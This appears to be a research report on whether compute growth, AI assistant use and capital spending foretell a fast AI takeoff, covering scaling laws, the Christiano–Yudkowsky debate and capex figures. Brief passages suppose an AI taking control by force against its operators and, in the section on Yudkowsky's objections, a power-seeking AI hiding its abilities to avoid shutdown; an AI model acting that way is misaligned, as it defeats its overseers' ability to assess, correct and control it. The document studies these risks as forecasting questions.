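# Model scaling, AI assistants and investment as signs of a coming fast AI takeoff

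## What is a fast takeoff, and what should be visible before one?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or a few years. Researchers disagree about whether one is coming and how much warning there would be. Because none has happened, they look for early signs. The trends they discuss most often are the growth of the computing power behind AI models, the spread of AI assistants, and the money that companies invest in both.

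A trend is a precursor of a fast takeoff only if it is more likely to appear when one is coming than when one is not. A large trend does not necessarily meet this condition. Railways and the internet also drew enormous investment, and changed the economy over decades.

The length of a takeoff matters because it sets how much time people have to react. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a study written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists consequences of a short one. Governments would have less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return. Researchers would have less time to test safety methods on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet do serious harm. AI progress would also have less time to spread around the world, so one company or country would be more likely to gain a decisive lead.

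### Ability, effect and smoothness

Writers differ on when a takeoff starts and ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as summarised by the research group AI Impacts, called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. On his scale, most of what people now call a fast takeoff is moderate. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means profitably and with less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. Davidson's period ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins, so two people who expect the same future can give different figures for the length of takeoff.

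Davidson draws a more important distinction between the capabilities takeoff, which is how fast AI systems improve, and the impact takeoff, which is how fast their influence on the world grows. A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can happen without the other. If regulation and safety concerns keep advanced AI out of most workplaces, and these barriers fall over several decades, the economy can change slowly even though capabilities improve quickly. If companies instead adopt more advanced AI with shorter delays, the effects can arrive over a shorter period than the capabilities did. In the extreme case, regulation holds the economic effect near zero until an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and takes control by force.

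There is already some gap between what AI can do and the effect it has. In *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing*, Estrada (2026) attributed this view to Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer. OpenAI sells the product, so Friar has a reason to attribute the shortfall to customers, but we would expect such a gap when a technology improves faster than firms reorganise.

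Economic output is the usual measure of impact, but it can understate AI's abilities. In the growth model Davidson uses, an unlimited supply of AI thinking raises output only about fourfold if the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stay fixed, because thinking can't replace physical inputs, such as those needed to build a house. Output also lags behind abilities, so dangerous ones could exist well before statistics show faster growth.

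Smoothness is separate from speed. Progress is continuous if each step follows closely on the last, and discontinuous if one step leaps far ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a leap by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the usual rate. If scores double every year and a new system arrives immediately after the last but scores eight times as high, the leap is worth three years. Large leaps are rare across all technologies, and AI Impacts finds no convincing argument that AI will be an exception, though it treats the question as open.

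Continuous progress can still be very fast. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is close in height to the points beside it but the slope is still steep. The older term "slow takeoff" obscures this, because for years it meant a gradual takeoff, even when the people using it expected the whole transition to take only a few years. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* says that newcomers take the phrase to mean that powerful AI is far off, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

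### Two feedback loops

Each of the three trends contributes to the next. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts its data well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, this takes. With more compute, developers can train larger models on more data. Better algorithms achieve better results with the same number of operations, so researchers also use the term effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company uses four times the compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute rises twelvefold.

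Companies pay for compute before it earns them any money. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, which in AI are mostly chips, servers and data centres. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, either build these assets or rent them. They mainly sell access to AI assistants, which are general-purpose models that people use through chat or inside other software. An AI agent is an assistant that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

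The first loop is commercial. Investors pay for computing capacity, and developers use it to improve their models by running experiments and training larger ones. Better models can do more kinds of work, so more people pay for them and existing customers use them more. The revenue pays for part of the next round of capacity, and its growth persuades investors to fund the rest. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, from January 2026, calls this a "flywheel" in which "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation".

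OpenAI supports this by noting that its revenue tracked its available compute over three years. That is consistent with the loop, but also with the simpler explanation that demand grew for other reasons and the company bought machines to meet it. Any link in the loop can also weaken. For example, additional compute may yield smaller improvements, or customers may find last year's model good enough. And because investors pay in advance, the loop can run for some time on expectations alone, so capex is direct evidence of investors' beliefs about AI but only indirect evidence of its capabilities.

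The second loop is in AI research itself. AI systems help to write code, run experiments and find better algorithms, which produce AI systems that can help more. The strong form of this loop, in which AI automates AI research and progress accelerates dramatically, is commonly called an "intelligence explosion". AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra uses the term in an October 2025 interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*. If better algorithms alone drive the acceleration, with no growth in hardware, it is called a software intelligence explosion.

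The second loop worries people more than the first because each doubling in the pace of AI research could come sooner than the last. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six and the one after that three, the series 12 + 6 + 3 + … adds up to 24, so any number of doublings would fit into two years. Something would stop the process before then, but research could speed up a great deal first. If research instead gets harder faster than the AI researchers improve, the doublings might take 12, 24 and 48 months, and the acceleration would fade even though the loop still existed. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how quickly good ideas run out and on how much research needs things other than thought, above all computers for experiments, because doubling the workforce without adding computers does not double the results.

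At least one frontier developer has made the second loop an explicit goal. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's securities filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. He says Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not close the loop.

The first loop depends on customers, so its growth is visible in financial accounts, user counts and construction sites. The second uses the hardware and money that the first supplies, but because it doesn't need customers, it could speed up inside a single company for months before outsiders saw much of it.

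### Christiano's argument that large effects come first

"Takeoff speeds", a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, makes the best-known case for expecting visible precursors. He argues that before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, someone can build a slightly worse one, because worse versions are easier to make, and that the slightly worse one would already matter a great deal. If so, the most powerful systems will arrive in a world that weaker systems have already changed.

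Competition for profit strengthens the argument. If it is profitable to raise a huge sum to train an AI that could take over the world, a competitor could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that merely transforms several industries, and profited in the meantime. Investors who foresee this will fund the earlier AI. Heavy spending and wide use therefore come before takeoff, and progress at the frontier is gradual because many competitors quickly make the easy improvements.

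Christiano made the claim testable by defining a takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A milder version requires an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. The world economy has recently taken 19 to 25 years to double, so even a "slow" takeoff would be by far the fastest economic change on record. AI Impacts looked for past exceptions to this pattern, meaning periods in which world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over four times as many. It found only a few, all before 3000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture.

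Smooth progress in AI can fail this test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. The AI-driven part can grow steadily and enormously for years while it is still too small to move the total. In a reply to that post, Christiano worked out where the boundary lies. He assumed that AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output is 100, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is also 100, because the total then goes from 200 to 400. Four years earlier AI output was about 1, so the total had already roughly doubled by the time the one-year doubling began. The takeoff barely counts as slow, because ordinary growth in human output makes that earlier rise a full doubling.

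If AI output instead grows fivefold a year, the one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is only a third of human output. Over the four years before that, total output has grown by only about half, even with human output growing at an ordinary 3% a year. This is a fast takeoff by the test, even though AI output grew without any jump.

Christiano accepted much of this. In the same reply he raised his probability of failing the test from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with nearly all of it on worlds close to the boundary. His probability for the most abrupt scenarios had fallen below 10%. He also expected several things to slow the growth of output, such as the need for people and AI to work together and the slow growth of physical capital. He thought the biggest remaining question was how large AI revenue becomes before AI is transformative. If it reached tens of trillions of dollars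 a year, a slow takeoff would be very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff was slow would depend heavily on how investors value the technology.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has argued for a sudden takeoff since the 2000s, answered the essay in 2021, first in written comments and then in a long exchange with Christiano. Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* sorts the objections into those about what would show up on a graph and those about how AI works.

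Large effects can begin late, partly because law and bureaucracy delay the use of new abilities. Alexander says Yudkowsky is serious when he suggests that AI may end the world before ordinary buyers can get self-driving cars, since only the cars need a regulator's approval. Another of his examples is Covid vaccines, which scientists designed in days. Most of the remaining time was spent getting permission to sell them. If much of the economy works like this, AI could become very capable without changing the trend in economic output until it can get around these obstacles.

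A capable AI might also hide what it can do. A system that wants power, and expects its operators to shut it down if they learn its abilities, would do best to appear weaker than it is. Economic data from that time would then understate how far AI had come.

Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that small improvements can cross a threshold. His example is a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, and after ten thousand generations less than a ten-thousandth of it is left. If the average is 1.001, only 0.2% higher, the reaction grows more than 20,000-fold in the same number of generations. A machine that improves itself could have a similar threshold, and the version just below it would give little sign of what the version just above would do. He sees the same pattern in evolution. Human brains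 are not very different from chimpanzee brains, but chimpanzees have nothing close to a space programme.

Finally, the decisive advance may come from an area that few people are funding. The Wright brothers' budget was trivial next to what the world then spent on transport. A small team at DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, while other companies were putting billions into other software. Yudkowsky grants that total AI investment might reach a trillion dollars before takeoff, but he argues that the system that matters could still be an odd prototype with little funding because only its builders believed in it.

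Christiano had replies to most of this. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a large unused potential. AI companies constantly select for usefulness and will pick up such gains as soon as they can. Alexander compares the chimpanzee to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it finally does, but few companies make that mistake. Christiano also expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. On prototypes, he thinks new approaches usually start out worse than old ones, and that in big fields money and attention arrive well before the new approach overtakes the old one.

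That reply leaves the chimpanzee analogy weak, and Alexander came to agree. The nuclear pile is harder to dismiss. "Mediocre before great" is surely true, but the interval could be five years or five days, and only measurements of how AI affects AI research can narrow that down. The objection about regulation is strong too. Regulation might keep world output flat, but that gives no reason for capex to stay flat, or for a developer to hold back from using its own models in its own laboratory, where it needs hardly anyone's permission. Investment and the pace of research are therefore better places to look for early signs than economic growth.

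### What three hypotheses predict

Most positions in this debate are close to one of three. In the first, AI abilities level off, or they keep rising but spread through the economy as slowly as earlier technologies did. In the second, progress is continuous and fast, driven by the two loops. In the third, AI abilities stay modest until some threshold or discovery, then jump. A fast takeoff could follow the second or third pattern.

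| | Compute and capex | Use and revenue | Pace of AI research | World output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau or slow diffusion | Rise, then level off as returns disappoint | Grow for years as firms adopt AI | No lasting acceleration | Slightly faster growth over decades |
| Continuous but fast | Rise steeply until money, chips or power run short | Rise steeply, probably into the trillions of dollars | Speeds up in steps that people can measure | Speeds up, perhaps only late |
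| Sudden jump | Large or small | Large or small | Little change before the threshold | Little change before the threshold |

The continuous hypothesis nearly requires investment in AI and use of it to be large and growing before takeoff. The jump hypothesis is compatible with that growth but doesn't require it, so the growth counts in favour of the continuous hypothesis. If AI were still a small field with few customers, that would be a serious problem for Christiano's view but not for Yudkowsky's.

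Christiano has put numbers on this. Suppose that someone who expects a jump has no idea how large annual AI revenue will be beforehand, and spreads the probability evenly over the six factors of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion. Revenue of $100 billion is four factors of ten above the bottom of that range, so the jump hypothesis implied only a one-in-three chance that revenue would get that far. The continuous hypothesis made it nearly certain. Someone who began with even odds between the two should now favor the continuous one by about three to one.

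Someone who expects a jump can refuse the bet by arguing that a theory about what happens after a threshold doesn't predict chatbot earnings, just as the conservation of energy doesn't predict how quickly a particular atom will decay. Christiano answers that anyone who forecasts a jump from modest AI is also forecasting that earlier systems will not transform the world. That implies a ceiling on those systems' effect, and defenders of the forecast should say roughly where it is. His answer is persuasive up to a point, but an effect of $100 billion is still consistent with a ceiling between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

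The same evidence is much less useful for distinguishing continuous fast growth from a plateau. Both begin with rising investment and use, and differ only later, when research and capabilities either accelerate or do not. Large visible trends can therefore make a sudden jump less likely without making a fast takeoff much more likely.

### How far one observation should move a belief

An example with invented numbers shows how little a surge in investment can change the probability of a fast takeoff. Suppose someone puts that probability at 30%, and then capex on AI doubles in a year, an increase of hundreds of billions of dollars. The chance of such a doubling is 0.8 if a fast takeoff is coming and 0.7 if it is not, since ordinary optimism or a bubble would also produce it. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.73, or about 33%.

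Now suppose that AI doubles the pace of AI research, and that the chance of seeing this is 0.5 if a fast takeoff is coming and 0.1 if it is not. The weights are 0.15 and 0.07, so the belief rises from 30% to about 68%. This observation is less likely than the capex doubling under either hypothesis, but it moves the belief further because it is five times as likely if a fast takeoff is coming as if it is not. For capex, that ratio is barely above one.

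The absence of a sign is also evidence. With the same numbers, the belief would fall to about 22% if capex failed to double, a larger change than the rise if it did double. If the research doubling failed to appear, the belief would fall to about 19%.

Compute, capex and revenue are linked through the first loop, because capex buys the compute and the hope of revenue justifies the capex. Investor enthusiasm alone could raise all three, so it would be a mistake to apply the rule to each separately and multiply the results as if they were independent evidence.

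## How fast is the computing power behind AI models growing?

The computation that developers use to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the nonprofit research institute updated on 5 November 2026. At that rate training compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it is now roughly 10,000 times what it was in 2020. Related quantities are growing more slowly:

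| Quantity | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years |

The compute trend starts in 2020, the performance-per-dollar trend in 2023 and the chip sales trend in 2024.

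The fivefold annual growth is fast, but the rate is not increasing. Epoch AI gives it a 90% confidence interval of four to six. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data up to May 2024, found that the compute behind language models grew more than ninefold a year after 2017, as they caught up with the largest systems in the rest of AI. Growth then slowed to about fivefold a year in mid-2020. Individual models fit this fairly well. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2023. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. Fast, steady growth like this is consistent with both a continuous fast takeoff and a plateau that has not begun yet.

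The computing power that chipmakers sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip, but growth has since slowed to about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, called Rubin.

Training compute has grown about twice as fast as the supply of new chips. Developers can keep this up for a while by running chips for longer and using a larger share of them. They had room to increase their share in 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

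### Where the growth comes from

Developers can increase training compute by spending more or by getting more computation for each dollar. Spending grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and computation per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Multiplied together, these give 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth that Epoch measures. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add up, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the total. If budgets stopped growing, training compute would rise by about half each year instead of fivefold. The trend therefore depends heavily on investors and customers, and is weak evidence of what would happen without them.

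The close match is partly luck. Epoch AI estimated the 1.49 figure from chip sales between early 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66. Performance per dollar rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch also uses the peak speed on each chip's specification sheet. Real workloads rarely reach that speed, partly because memory improves more slowly than arithmetic, which leaves chips waiting for data. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took about 3.3 years to double.

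Training compute equals the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the length of the run. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips has grown by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of chips by 1.41. Together these give growth of about 3.6 times a year, somewhat below the 4.2 that Epoch finds by measuring compute directly in the same data. The two differ because many models lack a figure for one of the three factors. For models that have all three, the product grows 4.3 times a year. Longer runs contribute about a third of the growth, and developers cannot lengthen them indefinitely.

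The financial and physical breakdowns describe the same growth, so multiplying 5.2 by 3.6 would count it twice and give growth of nearly nineteenfold a year. The extra money buys more chips and longer runs, and a dollar buys more computation mainly because chips are faster. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is roughly 200 times as powerful.

### Scaling laws

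Companies pay for this growth because more training compute has improved models predictably. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the token that actually comes next.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along smooth curves as models, datasets and compute grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that became standard:

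L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The term containing N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term containing D is the loss added by limited data. Hoffmann's team estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

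Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of data takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan's team recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models, while Hoffmann's team found that model and dataset should grow at the same pace (*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, 2026).

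Hoffmann's team used their result to build Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94. With ten times the compute, parameters and data can each increase by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The loss then falls by less than 4%, to 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%.

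Recent measurements show gains of a similar size. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding-model company Magic, reports loss for four models, each with about ten times the compute of the one before. On private code that the models were not trained on, loss fell by 10%, then 9%, then 4%. On unseen mathematics problems, the last tenfold increase still cut loss by 9%.

OpenAI has also published a graph of how well its models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, predict unseen code after pre-training and before any later training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the graph as evidence that pre-training is still improving models. However, the graph plots the models by date, not compute, so better data and algorithms may explain much of the improvement.

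Loss does not translate directly into ability, so a 4% fall can matter more than it sounds. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, so the average loss hardly changes when a model learns to get a few hard ones right, such as the decisive step in a proof. Small gains in reliability also add up over long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 13% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will finish 61%. But loss can also fall because a model has learned more about obscure subjects, which helps hardly anyone.

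Among similar models, loss is still a good guide to performance. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found, in a controlled setting, that loss after pre-training strongly predicts how often a model solves a problem on the first attempt after further training. But scaling laws for loss don't measure useful work, so finding out what another tenfold increase in compute will do for programming or research requires measuring those abilities separately.

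### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Until 2024, pre-training used nearly all training compute. Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, typically used about a hundredth as much, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, developers found ways to put far more compute into reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. The model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming tasks, and training reinforces whatever led to success. The resulting "reasoning models" work through a problem at length before they answer, so they also use more compute to run.

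Epoch illustrates the saving with round numbers. A developer might have spent $200 million on pre-training a model and $2 million on post-training it. With the new methods, the developer could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, but it still did better on many useful tasks. Most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. The largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year over the same period, but they did not always produce the best models. Compute for the largest runs can therefore keep growing while compute for the most capable models stalls, or the reverse.

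Developers could scale up reinforcement learning very quickly only because they started from so little. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from China, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would reach 10% after four months and match pre-training after eight. Any large increase after that would also mean a large increase in total training compute. OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could not sustain the pace for more than a year or two, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

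Epoch therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5. A year later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026) reported that its training run was the largest in OpenAI's history and used more than 100,000 chips for pre-training. OpenAI's runs had stopped growing only temporarily, because reinforcement learning could improve models with relatively little compute.

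Reinforcement learning also follows a different curve from pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes the share of problems that a model solves, R, after an amount of compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solved at the start, A is the ceiling on that share, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, ten times C_mid brings 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times brings 99%, so the last tenfold increase adds very little. Developers can estimate the curve early in a run and predict the result.

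This levelling-off is weaker evidence for a plateau in AI than it may seem. No model can solve more than 100% of a fixed set of problems, so the curve has to flatten somewhere. Developers can move on to harder problems. The level at which the curve flattens also differs between training methods, so a better method can raise it.

The training trend excludes inference, which is the compute used to run a model, and the experiments that come before a final training run. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and was on course for $9 billion in 2025, while the final run for GPT-4.5 probably cost less than $500 million. Even complete records of final training runs would now cover only a small part of the compute developers use.

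Counting chips can also understate how much work AI models can do. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

### How much more each operation achieves

Gains in software efficiency multiply the growth in training compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and 225-fold in two years. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, effective compute grows 50-fold a year and 2,500-fold in two years. The growth rate of efficiency is very uncertain, and this uncertainty therefore matters more than the remaining uncertainty about the compute trend.

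The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gain in efficiency at two to six times a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about four times a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. He adds that his answer might change from day to day.

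Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only 1.6 times a year when training data and model size stay the same. This excludes gains from better data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the progress. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the price of reaching a given benchmark score, which fell five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes a fall of about threefold a year to algorithms.

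MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a high-end estimate of how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. Catching up is easier than leading because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation spreads abilities quickly, but it depends on someone having already trained the larger model, so 60× is the wrong figure for progress at the frontier.

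The rest of the disagreement comes from poor data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared pairs of models directly and got annual gains from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about ten, by a method it calls "quite unreliable". In an extreme case given by Ho, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 200 million-fold in a year.

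Many statistical estimates also assume that all developers have equally good software at a given date, which can be far from true. Magic, for example, matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, on unseen code with about a fiftieth of the compute.

More fundamentally, efficiency gains may depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, and its advantage kept growing with scale. At 2023 compute levels, the switch to Transformers accounted for 72% of the gains in the study, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from replacing Kaplan's balance of model size and training data with Hoffmann's. Much of the progress that seems to come from new discoveries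 could therefore come from these two older ones, which produced larger gains as developers used more compute.

If this is right, a halt in the growth of training compute would also slow improvements in efficiency. That would make a software intelligence explosion harder, since it has to run on a fixed stock of hardware. The evidence is thin, though. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the result for frontier models comes from extrapolating the curves by another five orders of magnitude. Better data might also work just as well without more compute, which the study did not test experimentally.

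### What developers no longer disclose

Leading developers have mostly stopped publishing how much compute they use. Epoch AI's list of notable models with compute estimates ends in September 2025 and doesn't include GPT-5, Claude 4 or Gemini 2.5. Grok 4 still has the largest training run that Epoch has estimated. The fivefold trend is therefore well supported up to early 2025 and mostly an extrapolation after that.

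For closed models, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, remarks by executives and reported costs. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which it labels "speculative", with a probable range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. Estimates based on benchmark scores also assume a relationship between compute and ability, so nobody can use them to test whether that relationship still holds.

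The public figures for GPT-6 Astra are consistent with either a sharp slowdown in the growth of training compute or no slowdown. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the company used more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips to train it, according to 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026). Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at best. If 100,000 of them ran for 100 days at 40% of that speed, the total would be about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than twice Grok 4's and far below the trend. If the run took 200 days and used 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, the total would be about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly more than the 3.2 × 10²⁷ that fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would give by Astra's release date.

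A developer's total computing capacity is easier to estimate than the computing power used in a single training run, because outsiders can track chip sales and data centres. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimated this capacity for five leading developers, counting research, training and inference together.

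## How much is being invested, and what does the spending show?

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets, about 80% more than the roughly $410 billion they spent in 2025. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists 2026 plans of $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The 2025 total is a Goldman Sachs estimate that the marketing site Everything-PR cites.

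Other totals are higher, mostly because they include more companies. Adding SpaceX, which now owns xAI, brings the 2026 figure to as much as $828 billion. The market research firm TrendForce counts nine cloud companies: the first four, Oracle, and China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In October 2026, TrendForce forecast that their capex would rise by 106% in 2026 and another 60% in 2027, as reported in 金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026).

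| Companies | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | $410 billion | up to $740 billion | |
| The same four and SpaceX | | up to $828 billion | |
| TrendForce's nine cloud companies | about $465 billion | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |

None of these totals is purely AI spending. Amazon's, for example, includes warehouses.

The growth has surprised professional forecasters. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) covered all of the nine companies except ByteDance. A year later the forecast was $437 billion higher, far more than ByteDance alone could add. Epoch AI came closer by extending the trend. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the capex of hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, quadrupled in the three years after GPT-4's release, growing nearly 60% a year.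 Epoch had projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and the companies spent $156.1 billion.

### How much of the increase is computing power?

Capex is rising in 2026 both because companies are buying more computers and because computers cost more. TrendForce raised its forecast for capex growth in 2027 from 50% to 60% because it expects servers to cost more, shortages to push up component prices, and some suppliers to demand payment in advance. Higher prices raise spending without adding computers, and advance payments only move spending to an earlier date.

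In the same forecast, shipments of AI servers rise by about 36% in 2027, while their total value rises by more than 90%, from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion. The average server would therefore cost about 41% more. Some of the increase pays for more powerful machines, but TrendForce attributes it mainly to expensive components, above all memory.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projected that contract prices for server DRAM, a server's working memory, would rise by about 270% during 2026, after rising 64% in the second half of 2025. It put memory at 47% of the cloud companies' 2026 capex, or about $450 billion on the October forecast. If memory cost twice as much on average in 2026 as in 2025, a cautious assumption given those price rises, the same purchases would have cost $225 billion less at 2025 prices. Total capex would then have grown by 57% instead of 106%.

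TrendForce's forecast that memory will take 68% of capex in 2027 is harder to believe. At the time, TrendForce expected total capex of about $1.3 trillion, according to DRAMeXchange, so memory would cost nearly $900 billion. On the newer $1.5 trillion forecast, it would cost over $1 trillion. Gartner (2026) expects memory revenue from all buyers, including phone and laptop makers, to pass $1 trillion in 2027. Nine companies are unlikely to buy almost all of that memory, so either TrendForce's share is too high or Gartner's total is too low.

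Even with these price rises, computing power has grown faster than spending because each generation of chips is more powerful. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, while capex roughly doubled in 2026. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, rose by about 65% in number but doubled in computing power.

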